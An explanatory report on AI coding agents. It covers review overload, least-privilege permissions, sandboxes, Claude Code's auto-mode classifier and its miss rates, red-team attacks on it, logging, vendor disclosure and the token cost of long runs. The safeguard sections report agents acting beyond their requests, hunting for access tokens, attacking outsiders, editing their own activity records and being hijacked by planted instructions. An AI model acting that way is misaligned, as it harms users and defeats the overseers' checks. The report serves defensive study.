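*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company as it began to produce more code than its reviewers could keep up with. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company put no limit on AI spending. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

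The company didn't reach its goal until the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the mandate and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that increase happened among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used AI, and the researchers can't tell how much of that part AI caused. They estimate that AI caused between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold increase.

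The company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The figures exclude spending on Cursor, so some of the growth probably came from developers switching from Cursor to Claude Code.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code to read grew even more than the number of pull requests.

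| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Before the mandate, 11% of pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were about 3.1 times as many pull requests and about 32% had no human review, so the number of unreviewed pull requests had risen roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but they had less time to do so because their workload had doubled and the changes were larger.

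He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This could mean that automated review made up for the lost human attention, or that the earlier human reviews had caught few serious faults. But these measures don't capture unnoticed faults, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new codebases and was enthusiastic about AI.

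Mistakes in code review are also easier to undo than mistakes in approving an agent's actions. A company can usually reverse a bad change after merging it, even if the reviewer approved it without reading it, but a developer who approves an agent's request to delete files that have no backup can't restore them.

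## Permissions, isolation and automated checks

People who approve each of an agent's actions can miss most of the dangerous ones, so companies also need safeguards that don't depend on human attention. Permissions and sandboxes first limit what the agent can reach, and rules and classifiers check each action before it runs. Logs then record the action, and version control or a backup may let someone reverse it.

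### What the agent can reach

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. An agent without permission to delete customer records can't delete them, even if nobody notices that it has misread a request, taken an overeager shortcut or followed planted instructions.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 applied this principle in several ways. One team's agent has read-only access to live systems, where it investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers. The agent works through a wrapper interface, a limited set of functions that hides the details of the live system. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Three teams let their agents make changes, which must pass rule-based checks in a sandbox before they reach the live system. Teams also reported deploying agents to their own employees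 first, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby. The teams relied more on such design choices for security than on dedicated security mechanisms.

Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging data but not from leaking it. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can also send messages can pass that data to a stranger. Read-only access also leaves more work to people. A read-only invoice agent could find the rounding error, but the developer would have to fix it.

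An agent with its user's access rights can't open records that the user couldn't. But users usually have far more access than any single task needs. If a developer can delete the live customer database, so can an agent they have asked to fix a rounding error.

Separate credentials for each task would be narrower, but someone has to predict which permissions the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that make this prediction automatically. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku did so in 11%. In those tasks the agent would have to ask the user for more access, or fail if nobody was there to grant it. Haiku, however, left more risk from permissions the tasks didn't need. Narrow credentials also give little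 protection if the agent can find broader ones, as the agent in Anthropic's log tried to do when it searched configuration files for access tokens.

The safety of a wrapper interface depends on the functions it offers. An agent that can restart a service but has no general command line can't wipe a disk, but GitHub's connector for agents offered functions that were dangerous in combination.

A sandbox limits everything the agent runs, including programs whose effects nobody predicted. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access, in an OS-enforced sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace. The operating system enforces these limits even if a planted instruction misleads the model. The agent can still ruin files inside the workspace, because the sandbox allows harmful changes there as well as useful ones.

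Each exception to a sandbox weakens it. If the invoice agent is allowed to download a library or query a test database, it gains a possible route out. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) chose a compromise, a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Even a permitted connection can be misused. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, agents attacked outsiders over an internet connection that the testers had allowed for downloading tools.

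### Fixed rules

Before an action runs, the harness can check it against fixed rules that allow it, block it or send it to a person. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies rules that block or ask before the action classifier sees the action, so the classifier can't overrule them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. OpenAI lets Codex run common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, without approval, and its administrators set some requirements that employees can't override.

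Fixed rules are predictable, but they mostly match the text of a command. A rule against deleting folders may not stop a script that deletes the same files one at a time. Many limits can't be written as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code. A rule against saving passwords in the code depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't check. The study's classifier estimated that built-in controls matched 16.6% of the security rules, and human labels suggested the true share was well below that. For the remaining rules, the developer relies on the model to obey, as Lemkin did when he told Replit's agent about the freeze.

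### How auto mode decides

An action classifier is meant to judge cases that a fixed rule can't. The best documented one is in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026. Two earlier steps allow most actions before they reach the classifier.

The first step is a list of allowed actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately, and so do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The second step allows edits to files inside the project folder without a check, since the developer can review them later in version control. The invoice agent's search for the rounding error and its edit to the code would both run without the classifier.

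Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, edits outside the project, work handed to another agent, and shell commands such as the one that runs the invoice tests. The classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version, and its instructions describe which systems the user trusts, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. By default, the only trusted system is the code repository in use. More than twenty blocking rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems.

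The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

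The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The first stage is quick but produces false alarms, most of which the second stage clears.

In the March design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because the agent might claim that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it, and the classifier might accept the claim. It also removes tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to upload a file of passwords, the classifier sees only an upload that the user never requested. A separate check scans tool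 outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

This restriction also withholds useful evidence from the classifier. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic kept the restriction after trying alternatives. When the classifier also received explanations and tool outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic had started to give the classifier some facts about the agent's environment. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier now receives information about which changes the developer would lose.

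Auto mode adds two further checks when one agent delegates work to another. Delegation can make an agent's own choice look like a user's request, so auto mode examines each instruction before the second agent receives it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of that agent's actions, in case something the agent read has hijacked it. If the review finds a problem, the first agent gets the results with a warning.

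When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. The agent keeps working, so a false alarm usually adds one retry. After repeated blocks, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, and a scripted run ends because it has no user to ask. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

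### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

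The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but the sample has only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

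In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The request was related to the action but didn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

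Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. With a miss rate of 17%, it blocks about 8 of the dangerous ones and lets about 2 through. About five out of six blocks are false alarms because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. The first stage alone would have produced about 850 false alarms.

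It is hard to judge a classifier by how often it blocks something, because false alarms add up over a session. Vorwerck reports that the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had about 26 actions, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce a block in about 10% of sessions even if none of the actions were dangerous.

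Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that auto mode and two competing checkers missed a much larger share of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

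The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which software component and which environment the agent could change. The three checkers now missed between 8% and 26% of the same unauthorised actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. When the agents received these fuller requests from the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Users can't expect quite such good results from their own instructions, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct. Still, briefly stating what is off limits may help more than a better classifier, since replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones from the same developers did not consistently reduce misses.

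### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see what the classifier would miss. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

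Some of that improvement could have come from tuning the classifier to the attacks Apollo had shared. On the unseen attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12% of these attacks too, the stronger version missed about 8%, so most of the gain seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic did not report whether false alarms increased. It also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

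Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions from May and June, which covered only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

These percentages depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic does not say. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, all flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among those would be 6.3%. If they flagged about 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they reacted to attempts that the classifier had blocked, the rate would be 2.4%. The reported gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe.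 Users also chose their own mode, so those who used auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects.

The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than typical manual approval, as Anthropic's study of paid testers also suggests, but it can't show how much safer. Even if auto mode is safer, the March results imply that some overeager actions will get through. At launch, Anthropic recommended still using auto mode in isolated environments, where an action the classifier wrongly allows can do less damage.

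### Checkers in other products

OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and must request permission for anything outside it, which a second agent approves or refuses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, it would have asked the user 720 times.

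OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, which may be harder to recognise. To test usability, OpenAI gave the reviewer requests that its employees had already approved, and the reviewer agreed with 99.1% of them. People sometimes approve dangerous actions, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed.

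Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer can fail. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also never reviews what happens inside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its purpose could submit a request that looked harmless.

Codex's reviewer reads some of the tool outputs that auto mode's classifier does not, and it can run its own read-only lookups. The checker in Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the same restriction as auto mode's. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of seeing tool outputs by running ten model configurations under a common procedure. Given the full rules but no tool outputs, the configurations missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, because the command contained only a job's number. They missed 4% when they also saw the outputs. However, text planted in the outputs could influence a checker that reads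 them, and the study did not test such attacks.

More information doesn't help if it doesn't affect the checker's decisions. Codex's reviewer rates how far the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the full rules, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and moderately risky but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

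### Logs and monitoring

A log can help people stop a run before it causes more harm and work out afterwards what went wrong, but it can't prevent the action it records. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and to trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

Ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, but not why. OpenAI therefore also logs what the user asked Codex to do, which tools the agent called and what they returned, and whether each approval or network request succeeded. When security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent analyzes these records for the security team. The team then decides whether Codex was doing what the user wanted, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs a response. If the invoice agent connected to an unfamiliar address, the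 log would show whether the developer had asked for a library from that site.

Logs limit damage only if somebody reads them in time. In the UK institute's incident, the unsanctioned activity continued for about three days because nobody had set up live monitoring. Logs also need protection from the agent they describe, since Mythos 5 edited its earlier public activity when someone challenged it. Auto mode's rules require the classifier to block attempts to disable logging, but a copy of the logs that the agent can't reach would be safer.

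Many monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can reveal a harmful plan even when the tool calls look harmless. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Companies that depend mainly on monitoring therefore can't assume it will work as well on the next model.

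### Undoing an action

When an unwanted action gets past every check, the remaining protection is to reverse it. Version control can restore any saved version of the invoice code, which is why auto mode allows edits inside the project. It can't restore changes the developer never saved to it. Regular backups can restore a database, provided that the agent can't delete them. Lemkin recovered his deleted records by restoring an earlier version.

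*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which a system runs each command in a sandbox, reports what it changed and rolls the changes back if the approving model rejects them. In one test, a user told an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had asked for it, and the tool overwrote part of the project's source code. The new system's report showed the overwritten file, so the approving model blocked the command and the agent copied the files itself instead of using the tool. In another case, a routine database update also deleted three tables. The agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

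Neither problem was visible in the text of the command or in the user's request, so a classifier that read only those had little chance of catching either. In these tests, the extra evidence raised the cost per task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the sandbox added between half a second and a second and a half to each command. But the system's designers chose these two cases to show its strengths. The system can roll back only what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't undo an email sent or a supplier payment made by a command.

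Some companies therefore still use manual approval for actions they can't undo. Vorwerck describes a manager at the health company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand.

### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent often cannot find out which of these safeguards the agent has. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each, such as sandboxing, internal test results and outside testing, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty.

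| Safeguard or disclosure | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Outside safety testing | 3 |

An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers used public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built only for coding or another single field, and it predates auto mode and Auto-review.

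The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of other agents often pointed to a report on the underlying model or published nothing. A report on the model leaves out much of what makes an agent safe or dangerous, including its tools, its memory and the limits its harness enforces.

Disclosure was worst for platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, with 66% of the safety entries empty. Many of these platforms leave the safeguards to the customer. Seven of the 13 described options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. Some let a customer stop an agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had information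 in one.

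## How the cost of a long run builds up

Each turn of a long run costs more than the one before. A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness resends the whole context every turn, and the provider bills for all of it.

### The same history on every turn

Suppose the first context contains *S* tokens and each turn adds *d* more, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. The first turn reads *S* tokens, the second *S* + *d*, the third *S* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *n* turns the model reads:

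total = *nS* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If *S* is 20,000 and *d* is 2,000, the model reads 120,000 tokens during the five-turn invoice repair. It reads 11.9 million in a 100-turn run and 43.8 million in a 200-turn run, so doubling the turns multiplies the total by 3.7. The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns. The second grows quadratically, or roughly with the square of the number of turns, and in this example it exceeds the first after 21 turns.

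The example's 2,000 tokens per turn is close to what real agents add. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, in which the models used most often were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On turns where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session in public logs from GitHub's cloud coding agent. With the example's values, a 46-turn session would read about 3 million tokens.

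Anything large that enters the context early adds many tokens to a run, because the model reads it again on every later turn. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens. If an agent opens one on turn 10 of a 100-turn run, it reads the paper again on each of the remaining 90 turns, which adds 11.25 million tokens and nearly doubles the run's total.

The formula assumes that nothing leaves the context, but harnesses do shorten it, for example through compaction. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied Deep Research, a Microsoft agent that answers questions by searching company documents. Its median context grew from 9,764 tokens on the first model call to 41,045 on the 11th and 68,118 on the 30th, so growth slowed. In 91% of sessions with more than one call, the context shrank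 at least once, and the median reduction cut it to 24% of its previous size.

Compaction was much rarer in the coding logs, where it happened in 9.7% of sessions. Until the first compaction, the total number of tokens a run reads follows the quadratic formula. If the harness then keeps the context below a fixed size, that total grows only in proportion to the number of turns, though each turn may still read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

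### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a context and charges much less when the same context is sent again. The stored results can be reused only up to the first point where the new context differs from the old one. Adding a tool result at the end leaves the earlier part usable, but changing something near the start forces the provider to reprocess everything after the change.

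Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for long-running coding. In October 2026 that model cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing a million tokens in the cache cost $5 for five minutes or $8 for an hour, and reading a million back cost $0.20, which is 5% of the normal input price. The share is 10% on most other Claude models, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $0.20 read price for a model with an input price of $8, a share of 2.5%.

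The table shows the cost of the example run on Opus 5.5, assuming that 500 of the 2,000 tokens added on each turn are model output. We also assume that the provider stores each token once, for five minutes at a time, and never loses it.

| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Cached reads as a share of the cached bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.9 million | $48.60 | $4.43 | 53% |
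| 200 | 43.8 million | $177.20 | $12.77 | 68% |
| 400 | 167.6 million | $674.40 | $41.45 | 80% |

Caching cuts the bill by more than 90% in all three cases without changing the number of tokens read. Re-reading costs a twentieth as much, but that cost still rises with the square of the run's length. Doubling a run from 200 to 400 turns multiplies the cached bill by 3.2, and the factor for each doubling gets closer to four as runs get longer. With caching, the same re-reading budget therefore covers a run only about 4.5 times as long (the square root of 20) as it would without caching.

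Real bills are higher than the table's figures because tokens sometimes drop out of the cache and have to be stored again. On Opus 5.5, storing a token again costs 25 times as much as reading it from the cache. Suppose the developer leaves the agent waiting for ten minutes at the end of the 100-turn run, and the 218,000 tokens in its context drop out of the cache. Storing them again on the next turn costs $1.09, while reading them would have cost $0.04. The pause adds about a quarter to the cost of the run.

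In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. *TokTier* (2026) cites a similar rate, 94.2%, for a public set of logs from autonomous coding agents. The rate for Microsoft's Deep Research was only about 80%. The table uses a rate of 98%. The same 100-turn run would cost $5.84 at the coding logs' rate and $14.80 at Deep Research's. A company that budgets for an agent therefore needs to know its own cache rate as well as the list price.

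Users' pauses caused many of the cache misses. When a turn followed a tool result, 97.5% of its input came from the cache, compared with 84.4% when it followed a user message. Misses began to appear after pauses of more than five minutes, and after an hour the cache was almost always empty. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through every human pause would have reduced total cost by at most 12.8%. Pauses for approval could also cause misses if the user takes long enough to answer.

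### What real agents' bills consist of

At list prices, cached reads made up 59.5% of the cost of the logged coding sessions, newly processed input 29.2%, and output 11.2%. The median turn read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 other input tokens, and wrote 214. Each output token costs far more than a cached one, but agents write so little per turn that rereading the session's history still makes up most of the cost.

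Those shares depend on the price of a cached token, which was 10% of the input price for nearly all the models in the logs. At Opus 5.5's rate of 5%, cached reads would make up about 42% of the bill for the same usage, roughly level with fresh input. When cached reads are cheaper, a cache failure costs a company more relative to the rest of its bill.

Other recent data from deployments show the same imbalance between input and output tokens. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. In the four Microsoft products that Arya and colleagues studied, context made up at least 98% of all tokens.

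Costs were very uneven across logged sessions. The median was $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more each. The quadratic formula would produce a pattern like this even if session lengths varied only moderately, and they varied a great deal. The dollar figures are less general than the pattern because the developers were Zhu and colleagues' own group, using agents for their research. The study also priced their tokens at list rates, regardless of what they paid.

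### Spending more without solving more

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed controlled study of agents' token use. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with four independent runs per problem, all in the same harness. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the study is better evidence about patterns than about current prices.

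On average, a problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that the model answered in one reply without tools. Most of the difference was in input tokens. If each turn adds a steady amount, input grows quadratically, which is slower than the exponential growth Bai and colleagues describe. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest cost at every stage of the work, from exploring the code to checking the repair. Cached reads rose steadily from turn to turn, while total cost jumped when a turn brought in something new, such as a file or test output.

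In the paper, for a given model and problem, whichever of the four runs used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. Fairly similar runs can differ by this much, since the agent in the example above doubles its reading if it takes 145 turns instead of 100. The paper's most quoted figure, that two runs on the same problem can differ up to 30-fold in tokens, is the extreme.

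When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Each repeated view adds the cost of an extra turn and puts another copy of the file in the context, which the model then has to read on every later turn.

The comparison counts against the idea that a larger token budget will by itself make up for a poor start. Agarwal and colleagues' review of the research reports the same pattern in several benchmark studies, where the extra tokens went to repeated file views, loops of retries, and further output after the agent had already found a working solution. The comparison can't show, however, that cutting off high-token runs would make agents more accurate. Repeated file views may be a symptom of an agent that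 is already lost, and some high-token runs did succeed.

Every model generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Harder problems naturally take more work, but Bai and colleagues think it likely that the models also had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

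Some models used more tokens than others even on the problems that all of them could solve. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used an average of 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so the price per token is a poor guide to the total cost of a task.

Neither people nor models were good at estimating the cost of a run in advance. Experts' ratings of how long a problem would take a developer were only weakly related to token use. Of the problems rated at over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Bai and colleagues also let each model inspect the code and forecast its own token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For two older Claude models, forecasting cost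 more than twice as much as doing the task, while for GPT-5.2 it cost under 6% as much.

A forecast that weak might help identify jobs that will probably be expensive, but it isn't accurate enough for setting a budget. The latest models may forecast better, but no comparable test of them has appeared.

### Reasoning, retries and checking

Many models write out long reasoning before they act, and providers bill it as output. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the model Qwen3.8-27B with this reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased the number of tokens it produced by 75% on hard competition mathematics and by 21% on an easier set. The effect on a coding agent's bill is smaller than these figures suggest. Reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, but output was only about a ninth of the total cost across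 the two products. Reasoning costs more if the harness keeps it in the context, because the model then has to read it again on later turns.

Retries and checks add turns, usually late in a run, when the agent reads the most tokens per turn. In the example, the agent reads 780,000 tokens in the first 20 turns. If it finishes in 100 turns and then spends 20 more testing its work, it reads 4.8 million tokens in those 20, about six times as many. Testing is a normal part of the job. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a sixth of its turns on validation.

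*RoboTeam* (2026) shows how expensive persistence can be with recent models. In this benchmark, agents use camera images to control up to a dozen or so simulated robot arms on jobs such as building a mosaic from cubes. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the median task took 3.5 hours and 218 million input tokens, at least 90% of them cached. At Opus 5.5's prices, that much input would cost up to about $148, or $872 without caching. Nine of the tasks were relays, in which the arms pass objects to one another. In the median relay, every handover failed at least once, but the agents completed eight of the nine by trying again.

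The main system worked for a total of 258 hours on the 36 tasks, and 120 of those hours went to five tasks that reached the 24-hour limit without succeeding.

Harnesses also add computation that users didn't ask for, by inserting instructions and reminders into the context and making extra model calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analysed a day of activity from three deployed agents, found that this overhead had become a major source of computation.

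### Teams of agents

Dividing a job among several agents could save tokens. Two agents that each work for 100 turns read 23.8 million tokens in total, compared with 43.8 million for one agent that works for 200 turns. But the saving disappears if the agents have to keep each other informed, because every message one agent sends becomes part of another's history. Agents without a shared context also often look up the same things. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) traces the extra output of multi-agent coding systems to repeated file lookups by different sub-agents.

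In *RoboTeam*, a team's token use depended on how freely its agents communicated. The adaptive system starts with one controller, which brings in other agents only when there is work to share. A fixed hierarchy of agents used 1.9 times as many tokens as the adaptive system, and a fixed team of equals used 1.7 times as many. The median task involved 471 messages in the hierarchy and 421 among equals, compared with 184 in the adaptive system. The hierarchy finished the median task 1.3 times as fast as the adaptive system and the team of equals 1.2 times as fast, with no detectable difference in how many tasks they completed. All three arrangements were more than twice as fast as a single agent. A fixed team may therefore be worth the extra tokens when a deadline matters, but these results give no reason to expect better work from it.

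The multiple is higher for serial tasks, which can't be split because each step depends on the one before. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that on these tasks, teams with roles assigned in advance multiplied token use by 5.83 on average. When agents divided the work themselves, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster than smaller ones.

Debate, in which all the agents read one another's answers and revise their own, scales worst. In a team of *N* agents, each reads *N* − 1 messages per round, so five agents read 20 messages and 30 agents read 870. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested debate with 30 copies of a small, older model on difficult multiple-choice questions. After adjusting for how much the copies duplicated one another, debate used about 12 times as many input tokens as having each copy correct its own answer. It was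 also slightly less accurate (57.9% against 58.7%). A stronger model might gain more from debate, but its copies would still read just as many messages.

Teams of agents now use so many tokens that the expense limits research on them. *Worse Together* (2026), which studies agents that work for different users, reports that a team of Claude Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens in a single pass through the study's 74 scenarios, or about 46 million per scenario. It says that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments.

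### Memory and idle time

To offer cheap cached reads, a provider must store the results of earlier computation, and the fastest place to store them is the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. For every token in the context, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses whenever it produces a new token. These stored numbers are called the KV cache.

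Microsoft's models are confidential, so Arya and colleagues estimated the cache's size from the published design of an older model, Llama 2 70B. That model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of 128 keys and 128 values, at two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

On this basis, the 218,000 tokens at the end of the 100-turn example would take up 71 gigabytes of memory, most of the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100 processor. The median Deep Research session would need about 28 gigabytes at its peak. A newer model might need much less memory per token, which would reduce these estimates in proportion.

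Keeping the cache of every open Deep Research session in memory at its largest size would take an estimated 502 terabytes, about the capacity of 6,300 H100s. The models would be computing for only 5.6% of the time that this memory was in use. For the rest, the sessions would be waiting, sometimes for tools but mostly for users. Only 7% of the gaps between model calls came before a new user request, but they accounted for 93% of the idle time.

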